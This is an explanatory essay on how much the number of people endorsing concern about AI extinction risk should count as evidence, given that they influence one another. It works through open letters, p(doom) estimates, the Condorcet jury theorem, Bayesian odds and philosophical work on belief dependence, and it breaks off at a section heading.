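# Counting endorsers of AI risk concern: what agreement among many people shows when they influence one another

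## What counts as an endorsement of AI risk concern?

AI risk concern is the view that advanced artificial intelligence has a serious chance of causing human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. An endorser is a person or body that expresses this view, in public or in a survey. Endorsers include some of the world's most cited computer scientists, the heads of several companies that build the most capable systems, and a growing number of officials. Few other people can check the technical case themselves, so many infer that the worry is probably right because so many qualified people share it. Whether that inference is sound depends on what each endorser affirmed, and on whether the endorsers reached their views separately or adopted them from one another.

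People were arguing about who endorsed AI risk concern before today's AI systems existed. In Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, Scott Alexander recalls that around 2007 most people told him to come back when somebody other than internet crackpots believed in the danger. After Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and hundreds of academics and investors voiced concern, skeptics replied that no real experts in the field agreed. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, gathered leading researchers' signatures for a one-sentence statement. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) presents them as a coalition of experts who rank extinction by future AI among the gravest problems facing the world. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who heads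 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit. Tegmark put it more bluntly, saying of superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks, that "experts want to ban it".

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) recalls knowing that many very intelligent people disagreed with him, and that he had thought much less about AI than about climate change. He took this as a reason to read the arguments, and he remains far too uncertain to recommend a conclusion.

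### Four acts that get counted together

People endorse AI risk concern by signing a statement, answering a survey, giving a personal probability of catastrophe or adopting an official position. Commentators often add these up, though these acts commit people to very different things.

A signature commits the signer to a text that somebody else wrote, but in practice signers read loosely. The security technologist Bruce Schneier signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement in 2023. Days later, he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had taken the statement to mean that AI belongs in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war, and he conceded that he should have focused on the word "extinction". By then, newspapers had run headlines about experts warning of extinction.

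Schneier was not the only careless reader. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. For *Why They're Worried*, two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), sent 143 emails to early signers asking why they had signed. They received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 signers. A large majority did not foresee the apocalyptic scenario that parts of the letter described. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", and one anonymous signer had not read the whole text. Most wanted to slow a commercial race or get the attention of regulators and the public. Only a quarter of the people emailed responded, which is too few to estimate the share of doubters among all early signers, but their answers show that people, including experts, sometimes sign a letter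 without believing what it says.

Survey respondents, who are usually anonymous, tick a box or give a number in answer to questions that researchers wrote. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), roughly 40% of respondents to a survey by the group AI Impacts gave catastrophic outcomes more than a 10% chance. Researchers who run a survey know how many people they invited, unlike the organisers of an open petition.

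An official position commits an institution, but the officials who negotiated it may privately disagree with it. Affiliation is even weaker evidence of concern. Gowers sits on the scientific advisory panel of the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman announced in September 2026. He joined because he did not know how worried he ought to be, and he did not share Tsimerman's level of concern. A count of endorsers based on panel membership would still include him.

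### What a p(doom) leaves out

A p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI leads to catastrophe, is exact only when it comes with an outcome and a date, though it looks like the most exact of these commitments. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans above 10% "within the next decade". He did so during the public warnings by AI researchers that Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, covered for Axios. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes those words and a few lines later gives the estimate as a greater than 10% chance "by 2030". Hubinger had not changed his estimate, but if the danger accrues evenly, shortening the period to about four years multiplies the yearly risk by roughly two and a half.

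When people repeat a risk estimate, they can change the outcome it refers to as easily as the date. In 2023 Paul Christiano, a researcher on making AI systems do what people intend, gave a 22% probability to an AI takeover, 20% to most humans dying within ten years of the building of powerful AI, and 46% to humanity having somehow irreversibly messed up its future in that same period. The 46% includes bad futures in which people survive, and the ten years start at an event that may be decades away. He added that on different days he might say 33%, 50% or 66%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) includes the 46% in a list introduced as estimates of extinction risk, and *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives his estimate as "about 50%". A reader of either would not learn that he gave 20% to most humans dying.

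Reports of the p(doom) of Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern neural networks, also differ. *The Economics of p(doom)* places him at about 50% and *The AI Risk Spectrum* at 10–20%. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, reports a recent BBC interview in which Hinton called 10% "not unreasonable" and added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. Harford compares such numbers with the standard of Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, which requires tying a forecast to an objective measure, setting a deadline and waiting. Waiting is not much use for forecasts of human extinction, because nobody would be left to check them if it happened.

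Giving a p(doom) estimate also doesn't commit a person to any course of action. *The Economics of p(doom)* notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have mentioned estimates of about 10–25% while continuing to build AI.

### Three statements and their signers

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is a single sentence. Its signers agree that reducing the danger of human extinction from AI should be a "global priority", alongside other threats to whole societies, including nuclear war and pandemics. Signers of the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched two years later in October 2025, "call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports it. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026)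 contains 33 principles, on matters from monopolies to chatbots that make children dependent, and one of them repeats the 2025 demand almost word for word. According to *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), a coalition that included the Future of Life Institute drafted the declaration in several workshops and met in New Orleans to ratify it.

| | Sentence of May 2023 | Statement of October 2025 | Declaration of March 2026 |
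|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of text | A ranking of priorities | A call for a ban | A broad political programme |
| Place of extinction | Subject of the sentence | Last item in a paragraph of context | Absent |
| Kinds of signer | AI scientists and company executives, with other academics and public figures | Scientists, politicians, clergy and celebrities, then the general public | Unions, faith groups, advocacy organisations, small firms and individuals |

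Only the 2023 sentence requires a signer to affirm anything about extinction, and its claim is about priorities. Given the stakes, a person who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand could sincerely sign it. The 2025 context paragraph mentions economic obsolescence, lost civil liberties and national security before extinction, and a signer may want the ban for any of those reasons. The Declaration states that AI must not irreversibly limit people's agency over their future, which is close to the loss-of-control half of AI risk concern. But an organisation can endorse the whole document to protect jobs or children, and one endorser, the Project Liberty Institute, published reservations about the provisions on liability and competition.

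Campaigners treat the breadth of these lists as a strength. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* describes the 2025 signers as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. A commenter on *Statement on AI Extinction*, a forum announcement of the one-sentence 2023 statement, wrote that saying little "is essential for getting an impressively comprehensive list of signatories". A list that includes both Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, is good evidence that the wording offends neither side, but much weaker evidence that either of them has assessed the risk.

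Adding the three lists together would count some people more than once. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers, signed all three. Vardi, who signed the 2023 pause letter despite disagreeing with almost every line of it, also endorsed the Declaration. Within the Declaration's own list, more than a dozen individual endorsers give the Future of Life Institute as their affiliation, and the French Center for AI Safety appears twice among the organisations.

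### How far one voice moves the odds

Probability theory gives a way to say what an endorsement is worth. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, and the prior odds are the odds before a new piece of evidence arrives. The likelihood ratio of the evidence is how much more probable it is if the claim is true than if the claim is false. Bayes' rule joins them:

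new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that snow fell last night in a distant village. The prior odds are 0.2/0.8, or 1 to 4. Alice, who lives there, phones to report snow. She would do so with probability 80% if it had snowed and 20% if it had not, so her report has a likelihood ratio of 4 and raises the odds to 1 to 1. Ben, who is equally reliable, lives at the other end of the village and has not spoken to Alice. He also phones to report snow, which multiplies the odds by 4 again, to 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%.

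Then Carla phones with the same news. She has not looked outside and repeats whatever Ben tells her. Once Ben has reported snow, Carla is certain to report it too, whether or not any fell, so her report has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the odds stay at 4 to 1. A listener who mistook her for an independent witness would multiply the odds by 4 again and get 16 to 1, or 94%.

Alice's and Ben's reports count separately because they are independent given the truth, meaning that someone who already knew whether it had snowed would learn nothing more about Ben's report from Alice's. The reports are still related for a listener who doesn't know. Before anyone phones, the listener should expect Ben to report snow with probability 32%. After Alice reports snow, that probability rises to 50%, because her report makes it more likely that it snowed.

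If Carla had glanced out of her window before deciding whether to repeat Ben, and had repeated him 95% of the time on snowy mornings and 60% of the time on clear ones, her call would multiply the odds by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6. That would raise them to 6.3 to 1, a much smaller gain than Ben's call gave. Most endorsers of AI risk concern presumably fall between Ben and Carla, since they have heard others' conclusions and also done some thinking of their own.

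The likelihood ratio also explains why the wording of a statement matters. Someone who signs to protect jobs would be about as likely to sign whether or not AI threatens human survival, so their signature has a likelihood ratio near 1 for the claim about survival, however eminent they are.

### The missing denominator

A published list includes only the people who signed. Suppose organisers approach people who judge independently, each of whom would sign with probability 60% if the risk is serious and 40% if it is not. Each signature then multiplies the odds that the risk is serious by 1.5, and each refusal divides them by 1.5. If thirty people sign, the odds are multiplied by about 3,300 with ten refusals, unchanged with thirty, and divided by about 3,300 with fifty, but the published list is the same in all three cases.

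Nobody outside the organising groups knows how many people declined to sign the real statements, and nobody at all can know this for a petition open to the whole internet. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signers of the 2023 sentence at its launch. The Center for AI Safety checked their identities by email or personal contact and disclosed that leaders from Meta had not signed, but it didn't say how many people it had asked. The Future of Life Institute reported more than 15,000 signatures on the day the superintelligence statement appeared. A later count was 71,390, of which 5,000 came from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. When Tegmark said that experts want a ban, he had no percentage for them. In the same sentence he said that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence, which he could say because his institute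 had run a poll. (The 95% seems to be everyone who did not back unregulated development; 64% held that superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement on safety.)

In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* Tegmark writes that he personally invited the chief executives of all the American frontier AI companies to sign the 2025 statement and that none did, although Altman and Amodei had signed the 2023 sentence. But a refusal is hard to interpret. An employee of one leading company told him that only fear of the professional consequences kept them from signing. Tegmark offered such people a conditional pledge to sign if a chosen number of colleagues also signed. Although this may reveal hidden agreement, it makes each signature depend on the others by design.

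A count of endorsers is a little easier to interpret when they come from a group with a closed membership. On 16 September 2026, 42 Fellows and Foreign Members of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, signed *Mathematicians concerned about the pace of development of AI* (2026), a letter to the Society's president. Because the Society publishes its membership, a reader can work out what share of all members signed, but not what share of the Fellows the organisers approached.

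## When does a larger majority become more reliable?

Suppose a complete count, refusals included, showed most experts on one side. The usual reason for trusting such a majority is a theorem published in 1785 by the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, about how likely an assembly or court is to reach the truth by voting. That likelihood depends on how often each member is right and on whether members make their errors independently, and a count of the experts doesn't measure either.

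### Condorcet's theorem

A group votes between two options, exactly one of which is correct. Every member has the same probability p of choosing the correct option, called their competence, and p is more than one half. The votes are independent given the truth, as Alice's and Ben's reports of snow were. The option with more than half the votes wins, and the group has an odd number of members to prevent ties.

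From these premises Condorcet drew two conclusions. A larger group is more likely to be right than a smaller one, and the probability that the majority is right approaches certainty as the group grows without limit. Owen, Grofman and Feld (1989), in *Proving a Distribution-Free Generalization of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, write that probability for a group of n people as

P(n) = Σ C(n, h) × p^h × (1 − p)^(n − h), with h running from (n + 1)/2 to n

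where C(n, h) is the number of ways of picking h people out of n. Each term is the probability that exactly h members are right, and the sum takes in every h that makes a majority. With three people of competence 0.6, all three are right with probability 0.216 and exactly two with probability 0.432, so the majority is right with probability 0.648. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, give the figures for larger groups at the same competence: 0.753 for 11 people, 0.926 for 51 and 0.979 for 101.

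Adding two members to a group can change the majority verdict only if it was decided by one vote. Both newcomers must be right to correct a verdict that was wrong by one vote, and both must be wrong to overturn one that was right by one vote. The first change is more likely than the second whenever p is above one half, so the larger group is more likely to be right. Very large groups are nearly certain to be right because, by the law of large numbers, the share of correct votes tends to get closer to p as votes accumulate. If p is 0.6, a share below one half soon becomes almost impossible.

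By the same arithmetic, a majority becomes less reliable as the group grows if its members have a competence below one half. At 0.4, a majority of 11 people is right about 25% of the time and a majority of 101 only about 2%. The count does not show whether a group's competence is above or below one half. Goodin, List's co-author, points out that if a large electorate splits 60 to 40, average competence must be either 0.60 or 0.40, and somebody still has to decide which.

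Owen and colleagues proved that a very large group can succeed without equally competent members, as long as their average competence is above one half. In a small group, though, the majority can be right less than half the time even when the average is above one half. Suppose one person is always right and two are right 28% of the time. Their average is 0.52, but their majority is right only 48% of the time, because the person who is always right needs at least one of the others to agree.

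### Why votes go together without copying

Voters who follow one authority, or who copy whoever voted before them, break the independence premise, but people who have never met can break it too. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) imagine a government that asks its economic advisers in late 2007 whether a recession is imminent, and stops them from talking to one another. The advisers all read the same published figures, which make the banks look healthier than they are, and interpret them with the same theories, which wrongly assume that certain credit contracts rarely fail together. The shared figures and theories link the advisers' errors, as would bad weather that gave them all a headache.

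Dietrich (2008) uses a simple example in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified* to show that the votes are not independent. Suppose somebody knows the correct answer and learns that 99 of the first 100 voters chose the wrong one. If the votes were independent given the truth, this person would have no new reason to expect the next voter to be wrong. But any sensible person would expect it, because something has evidently misled the voters. A secret ballot doesn't help, because it keeps the voters from influencing one another but doesn't remove the misleading evidence.

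In a series of papers in the 1990s, Krishna Ladha worked out how much of Condorcet's theorem still holds when votes are correlated, including when a few schools of thought dominate. According to Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, models of this kind usually show that moderate correlation slows the approach to certainty without preventing it.

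In a 1993 paper, Ladha assumed that any pattern of right and wrong votes is as probable as the same pattern with the voters' names shuffled. By a theorem of Bruno de Finetti, such votes behave as if chance had first drawn one level of competence for the whole group and the members had then voted independently at that level. Ladha showed that, under some further technical conditions, the majority is more likely to be right than a single voter. But as Dietrich notes, the majority does not become certain to be right as the group grows, except in extreme cases.

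### Two premises that pull against each other

Dietrich and Spiekermann trace the group's hidden level of competence to the problem it faces, which they define as the correct answer together with everything that influences more than one voter, such as the published evidence, the prevailing theories, earlier discussion and the weather. Once these are fixed, only influences on a single voter can still vary, such as whether one adviser slept badly. The votes are therefore independent given the problem, even though they are not independent given the correct answer alone.

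This repair makes the competence premise harder to defend, because it must now hold for each problem separately. An economist may judge most yes-or-no questions about the economy correctly and still have been more likely to be wrong than right about 2008, when the data misled nearly the whole profession. Dietrich shows how easily an argument shifts from one meaning of competence to another. People defend judges' competence by considering their record over all criminal trials, then defend the same judges' independence by considering a single trial with its evidence held fixed. "One cannot have it both ways", Dietrich writes. Including more circumstances in the description of the problem makes the independence premise safer, but it also makes the description more likely to include something misleading, and voters do worse than chance on misleading problems.

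The majority of a large group can be less reliable than a single voter, even if voters are independent given the problem and are right more than half the time on average. In an example from Dietrich and Spiekermann, half of all problems are easy and half are difficult, and each voter is right with probability 0.99 on the easy ones and 0.49 on the difficult ones. A single voter is right 74% of the time. The majority of a very large group gets almost every easy problem right and almost every difficult one wrong, so it is right only about 50% of the time.

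To rule such cases out, they assume that competence is more often high than low. A competence of 0.6 must be at least as probable as 0.4, 0.7 at least as probable as 0.3, and so on for every pair of values equally far from one half. From this they prove that larger groups do better than smaller ones, but that even an enormous group can be wrong. As a group grows, its accuracy approaches the probability that the problem is easy, meaning that competence on it is above one half, plus half the probability that competence is exactly one half. If four problems in five are easy and the rest are difficult, accuracy approaches 80%.

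### A crowd that is right 80% of the time

Suppose the shared evidence points the right way with probability 0.8, in which case each person is right with probability 0.7. The evidence misleads with probability 0.2, and each person is then right with probability 0.4. Average competence is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.64. The table compares this group with one whose members have the same average competence but judge independently.

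| People | Majority right, independent votes at 0.64 | Majority right, shared evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 11 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| 31 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| 101 | 0.998 | 0.80 |
| Very many | Almost 1 | 0.80 |

Somebody who put the average of 0.64 into Condorcet's formula would expect a majority of 101 people to be wrong about twice in a thousand questions. With shared evidence it is wrong about one time in five. Accuracy peaks at 31 people and then slips back. When the evidence misleads, a majority of 31 still stumbles on the right answer about 13% of the time, and a larger majority loses that chance as well. (Size can hurt here because the example breaks the rule about pairs of values: a competence of 0.4 has probability 0.2 and a competence of 0.6 has none.)

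The crowd is sometimes wrong, but it does much better than its members, who are right 64% of the time. On the 80% of questions where the evidence is good, each person is wrong with probability 0.3 because of private errors. A very large majority cancels those errors, which adds 0.24 to accuracy. On the 20% where the evidence misleads, each person still has a 0.4 chance of being right, but a very large majority is almost certainly wrong, which lowers accuracy by 0.08. The net gain is 0.16. In the example with 0.99 and 0.49, the gain from good evidence is only 0.005, because the voters had almost no private errors to cancel, and the loss from misleading evidence is 0.245. So a crowd does better than its members when misleading questions are uncommon and people make many private errors on the others.

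That is a reason to prefer the majority to one expert picked from it, even for a reader who thinks the majority could easily be wrong. Dietrich and Spiekermann add that extra members only bring a group's reliability closer to its ceiling, while education and discussion can raise the ceiling by making difficult problems easier. A group that has argued at length shares more influences than a group of strangers, but its majority may deserve more trust if the argument brought out better evidence.

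### How far shared evidence can move the odds

Dietrich and List calculated how much an outsider's confidence should rise after hearing a jury's vote. In their model, all jurors see the same evidence, and a juror's competence is the probability of interpreting it as an ideal observer would. Even the ideal interpretation may be wrong, for instance if the wind blew an innocent person's hair to the crime scene.

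Under Condorcet's premises, as with the independent signers in the previous section, only the margin matters. Each vote of lead multiplies the odds that the majority is right by p/(1 − p), or 1.5 at a competence of 0.6, so the odds grow without limit as the lead grows. In Dietrich and List's model, however many jurors vote to convict, they cannot raise the odds of guilt by more than the evidence itself would if an ideal observer read it as pointing to guilt. If the evidence points the right way 80% of the time, whether the defendant is guilty or innocent, the votes can multiply the odds by at most 0.8/0.2, or 4. The right-hand column shows the results of their formula, again for a competence of 0.6.

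| Lead in votes | Odds multiplied by, independent votes | Odds multiplied by, same evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 58 | 3.8 |
| 20 | 3,300 | 4.0 |

After ten votes, additional votes add very little. A listener who began at 20% would reach 50% with a lead of twenty votes and would still be at 50% with a lead of twenty thousand. Dietrich and List conclude that even a unanimous jury of ten million might fail to establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

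In the earlier example with 0.7 and 0.4, a listener who knew both figures could get past this limit by looking at the size of the majority. In a very large crowd, about 70% agree on the right answer when the evidence is good, and about 60% agree on the wrong answer when it misleads. For a real question, nobody knows the figures well enough to tell these two cases apart this way.

The limit rises if each new person brings new evidence. Dietrich and Spiekermann's *Jury Theorems*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of doctors who each run a separate test on one patient for a virus. Even then, something in the patient's body might spoil every test. In the case of AI, an engineer who reports what an unreleased system did during testing adds new evidence, while another reader of a well-known essay adds at most another interpretation of it.

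### Where AI risk departs from the theorem

A court could in principle check how often its judges had been right in earlier cases. Nobody can do this for an AI catastrophe, because no earlier case exists. Dietrich argues more generally that competence on a single problem is hard to establish. An observer may see that the evidence strongly suggests one answer, and so expect nearly everybody to give it. Their competence is then close to 1 if that answer is correct and close to 0 if it is not, and the observer can't tell which without knowing the correct answer.

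In the handbook chapter *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann offer two replies to doubts about competence. First, a person applying the theorem needs to know only that competence is above one half. Second, they argue that people are unlikely to stay worse than a coin toss, since anyone who noticed being wrong more often than right could reverse every judgement. But people can notice this only after learning the right answers, which aren't yet known for AI catastrophe. Experts do have a record on nearby questions, such as when an AI system would pass a given test. That record is useful here only if people who are good at predicting progress are also good at predicting catastrophe, which nobody has been able to check.

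Another approach treats the voters' competence as unknown. Romeijn and Atkinson, in *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence*, spread probability evenly over the possible levels of competence and then revise it in light of the vote. The vote therefore provides information about how competent the voters are, but it can't show whether they tend to be right more or less than half the time. Suppose a listener thinks every level from 0 to 1 is equally likely, whichever answer is correct. A vote of 80 to 20 is then as probable if the 80 are wrong as if they are right, so it doesn't change the odds that their answer is correct. Confidence that endorsers tend to be right has to come from somewhere else, such as the quality of their arguments.

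Jury theorems also assume that voting doesn't change the fact being judged. A verdict doesn't affect whether the defendant committed the crime, but people who warn about AI hope to change what happens. If their warnings lead companies to take precautions and no catastrophe follows, the endorsers may still have been right about the danger. The claim they are judging is better understood as the chance of catastrophe if developers carry on as they are. If developers change course, events will never settle that claim directly.

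Many endorsers give a probability, which becomes a vote only when somebody chooses a threshold. If a "serious chance" means more than 10%, about 40% of AI Impacts respondents see one, which is a minority. If it means more than 5%, those who see one could be a majority, even though no respondent has changed an answer.

One could average the probabilities instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a theorem for averages: if people's estimates of a quantity are independent, come from the same distribution and are correct on average, the mean of very many estimates converges on the true amount. This suits a quantity such as temperature, where some people guess too high and others too low. But the theorem depends on the estimates being correct on average. If the same reading pushes everybody's estimate up by ten percentage points, the mean of a million estimates is still ten points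 too high.

A p(doom) also has no obvious true value. AI will either cause a catastrophe by a given date or not, so the outcome can only be 1 or 0, and an average of 15% matches neither. A reader could treat the average as an estimate of the probability that the available evidence supports. Averaging then removes individual misreadings of that evidence, but the result is still only as good as the evidence people share.

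Very specific claims cause a further difficulty, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the problem of incredible truths. Experts can easily recognise that global temperature will rise. But if it will rise by exactly 2.3 degrees, most of them will not recognise that, because the same evidence fits many nearby figures. The claim that AI will kill all humans within the next decade is similarly specific, so even if it were true, a large majority of competent people might reject it.

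A minority of endorsers can still be strong evidence for such a claim. Suppose that each expert, judging independently, would endorse it with probability 30% if it were true and 5% if it were false. An endorsement then multiplies the odds by 6, and a refusal multiplies them by 0.70/0.95, or about 0.74. The count therefore favours the claim once about 15% of the experts endorse it, so a vote of 80 to 20 against would raise the claim's probability. The result depends heavily on the 5% figure, which somebody would have to estimate.

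## Do people who share the same arguments add evidence?

The experts in the last example judged independently, but many endorsers of AI risk concern have read the same few arguments. A reader who knows those arguments may wonder why it matters how many other people found them convincing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest endorsers, formalized the reasoning behind this doubt in *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007).

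### Once the argument is in hand

A fact B screens off a fact A from a claim H when

P(H | A and B) = P(H | B)

where the upright bar means "given". Anyone who knows B learns nothing more about H from A. Yudkowsky's illustration is a pavement with a sprinkler that runs for a tenth of the night. While it runs, the pavement is slippery with probability 90%, so somebody who knows only that it is night should say 9%. Somebody who knows that it is night and that the sprinkler is on should say 90%, because night makes the pavement slippery only by way of the sprinkler.

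Yudkowsky argues that if a claim is true, good arguments for it tend to exist, and experts who meet those arguments tend to believe it. The experts' belief is therefore evidence to an outsider that good arguments probably exist, but it adds nothing once the outsider knows the whole argument. In one of his examples, a famous geologist and a fourteen-year-old delinquent each make a surprising statement about rocks. A listener sensibly believes the geologist and doubts the boy. If both then give equally good technical arguments, with references that check out, the geologist is at most slightly more credible.

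This holds only for a listener who can follow every step of the argument and knows everything that persuaded the expert. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody fully meets these conditions. An expert is more likely to know of contrary evidence that the argument may omit, and judging a single step may take decades of experience. Yudkowsky would therefore believe the physicist E. T. Jaynes slightly more than himself if both made the same statement about probability, even though he has found an error in one of Jaynes's books.

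An early commenter on the post thought it understated the difficulty. Experts rarely give full technical cases to people able to judge them, and the argument they state is often a small part of what convinced them. Another commenter, writing 17 years later, added that popular cranks win over audiences who wrongly believe they can follow the technical details. A partial inspection may well miss a single flaw that ruins an argument.

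In an invented example, a reader thinks an argument is 50% likely to be sound, inspects it and finds nothing wrong. If the reader would miss a flaw 90% of the time, this raises the probability that the argument is sound only to 53%. If a specialist who misses flaws 20% of the time then reports finding none, the probability rises to 85%. The reader learns a lot from the specialist's report despite already having the whole argument.

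### Goldman's test for a second opinion

Alvin Goldman, a philosopher, had worked out when a second believer adds anything to the first. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, supposes that X and Y both believe H and that a novice has already taken X's belief into account. Y's belief then multiplies the odds of H by

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false)

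The 0.95/0.60 for Carla, who glanced out of her window before repeating Ben's report of snow, was a ratio of this kind.

A follower's agreement adds evidence only if the follower is more likely to agree with the guru when the guru is right than when the guru is wrong. A slavish follower agrees either way, and so adds nothing, despite being exactly as reliable as the guru. A follower who sometimes refuses may also add nothing. If Y goes along with X 80% of the time whether or not X is right, Y is what Goldman calls a non-discriminating reflector, and Y's agreement is no evidence that X is right. Y could add evidence by running a separate experiment, or by starting from X's reasons, looking for objections that X never considered, and accepting the conclusion only after answering them. A person who learned an argument from somebody else can therefore still add evidence for its conclusion.

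Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, replied that Goldman's principle is not true in general. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, a Portuguese-language survey of the debate, explain his main argument with a weather forecast. People who repeat a forecaster's prediction may know nothing about the weather and still be good judges of forecasters. Their agreement is then evidence that the forecaster is reliable, and so evidence for the prediction.

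Suppose a listener thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be excellent, meaning right 90% of the time, or no better than a coin toss. If rain and no rain seemed equally likely beforehand, a forecast of rain raises the probability of rain to 70%. A neighbour then repeats the forecast. She has no evidence of her own about the weather, but she follows excellent forecasters 80% of the time and useless ones 20% of the time, so her agreement raises the probability to 82%. More neighbours who each judged the forecaster independently would raise it further, but never past 90%, because their agreement is evidence only about whether the forecaster is excellent.

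Goldman's ratio gives the same answer. For this listener, the neighbour agrees with a correct forecast 59% of the time and with a wrong one 30% of the time, a ratio of about 2. For a listener who already knows that the forecaster is excellent, the ratio is 1 and the neighbour's agreement adds no evidence. Coady is right that a pure follower's agreement can be evidence, but it only helps a listener who is still unsure how reliable the source is.

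### What makes one opinion depend on another?

Philosophers also encountered this problem when debating whether people should change their minds when equally able people disagree with them. In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2006), Elga argued that they should give the other person's conclusion the same weight as their own, but he set aside how independently several such people had judged. In 2010 he called it "completely uncontroversial" that a further opinion should count only to the extent that it is independent of those already counted. Thomas Kelly, who takes the opposing side in the debate, wrote in the same year that "numbers mean little in the absence of independence", and pointed out that the case for a religion would be no stronger if its members had had more children.

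Jennifer Lackey challenged this agreement in 2013 by asking what dependence is. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* sets out Lackey's argument with a logic exam. Anna gives one answer, Beth gives the opposite one, and Chad copies Beth. All three are equally good at logic, and Chad's answer seems to add nothing. Lackey replies that this depends on how he copied. If he checked Beth's answer, or made sure that she was reliable, his agreement carries some weight. If he would have copied anything, he is no longer the others' equal as a reasoner, and his opinion lacks weight for that reason alone. Neither explanation needs a principle about dependence.

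A stronger principle, that even partly dependent opinions add nothing, also fails. Two experts who rely on the same new book each use their own expertise in reading it, so a novice who hears from both has more reason to believe its claim than a novice who hears from one. Lackey concluded that no definition of dependence would make the principle true.

Barnett gives a case that her reply doesn't cover. Millions of people tell the sex of a chicken from its strut, and Dawn tells it from its head movements. Each method is right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies either one. The millions judge one chicken to be male, and Dawn judges it to be female. An onlooker should be undecided, because the millions together amount to one use of one method. This is so even though the millions reason as well as Dawn does, and even if they have never met.

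An onlooker could have predicted the agreement both when Chad blindly copied and among the chicken experts. By Barnett's definition, one opinion depends completely on another if a rational observer who knew only the second could predict the first with certainty. Agreement adds evidence only to the extent that the observer could not have predicted it. Suppose Beth is right five times in six. If Chad always accepts her answer, even after a perfunctory check, his agreement leaves the probability that it is right at 83%. If he catches half of her mistakes, his agreement raises it to 91%. If he works separately and is as reliable as she is, it rises to 96%. It can go higher if their skills are complementary, so that they seldom make the same mistake.

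Agreement can be unpredictable and still add no evidence. In another of Barnett's cases, Chad rolls a die and copies Beth's answer unless it shows a six, in which case he writes the opposite. Nobody can be certain that they will agree, but his agreement adds no evidence because the die has nothing to do with logic. He agrees five times in six whether Beth is right or wrong, so Goldman's ratio, which compares those two probabilities, is one. Barnett's definition identifies agreement that was bound to happen, but the ratio is still needed to measure how much evidence any other agreement adds.

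Barnett also considers a situation close to that of AI risk, in which Beth invents an argument and Chad finds it convincing. How much evidence Chad's agreement adds depends on how likely he was to accept a good argument from Beth and how likely he was to accept a bad one. If Beth is charismatic enough to persuade him either way, his agreement adds very little.

### Several advisers at once

Bayes' rule can handle any number of advisers by taking their reports one at a time. Each report counts according to how probable it was, given the earlier reports, if the claim is true and if it is false. As Mulligan, in *The Epistemology of Disagreement*, admits, this asks for more probabilities than anybody could supply. He recommends a shortcut by the statisticians Christian Genest and Mark Schervish:

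new confidence = old confidence + Σ λ × (reported confidence − expected confidence)

The sum runs over the advisers. The weight λ represents how much independent insight an adviser adds to that of the listener and the earlier advisers.

Mulligan gives the example of three equally successful professional gamblers who are each 80% confident that a certain horse will win. The first judges horses by their appearance on the morning of the race. The second uses the same method, so the first already expected a report of 80% and doesn't change her confidence when she hears it. The third uses a mathematical system based on past results. The first gambler had expected that system to produce a figure of about 40%, and she gives its result a weight of 0.3. Although all three agree, her confidence therefore rises by 0.3 times the 40-point difference, or 12 points, to 92%.

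The weights, the expectations and the size of the change are all the gambler's own estimates. Still, the formula shows why another signature from a well-known endorser should hardly change the view of a reader who expected it, while a signature from a prominent doubter could.

### Ten people who check a proof and ten who hear about it

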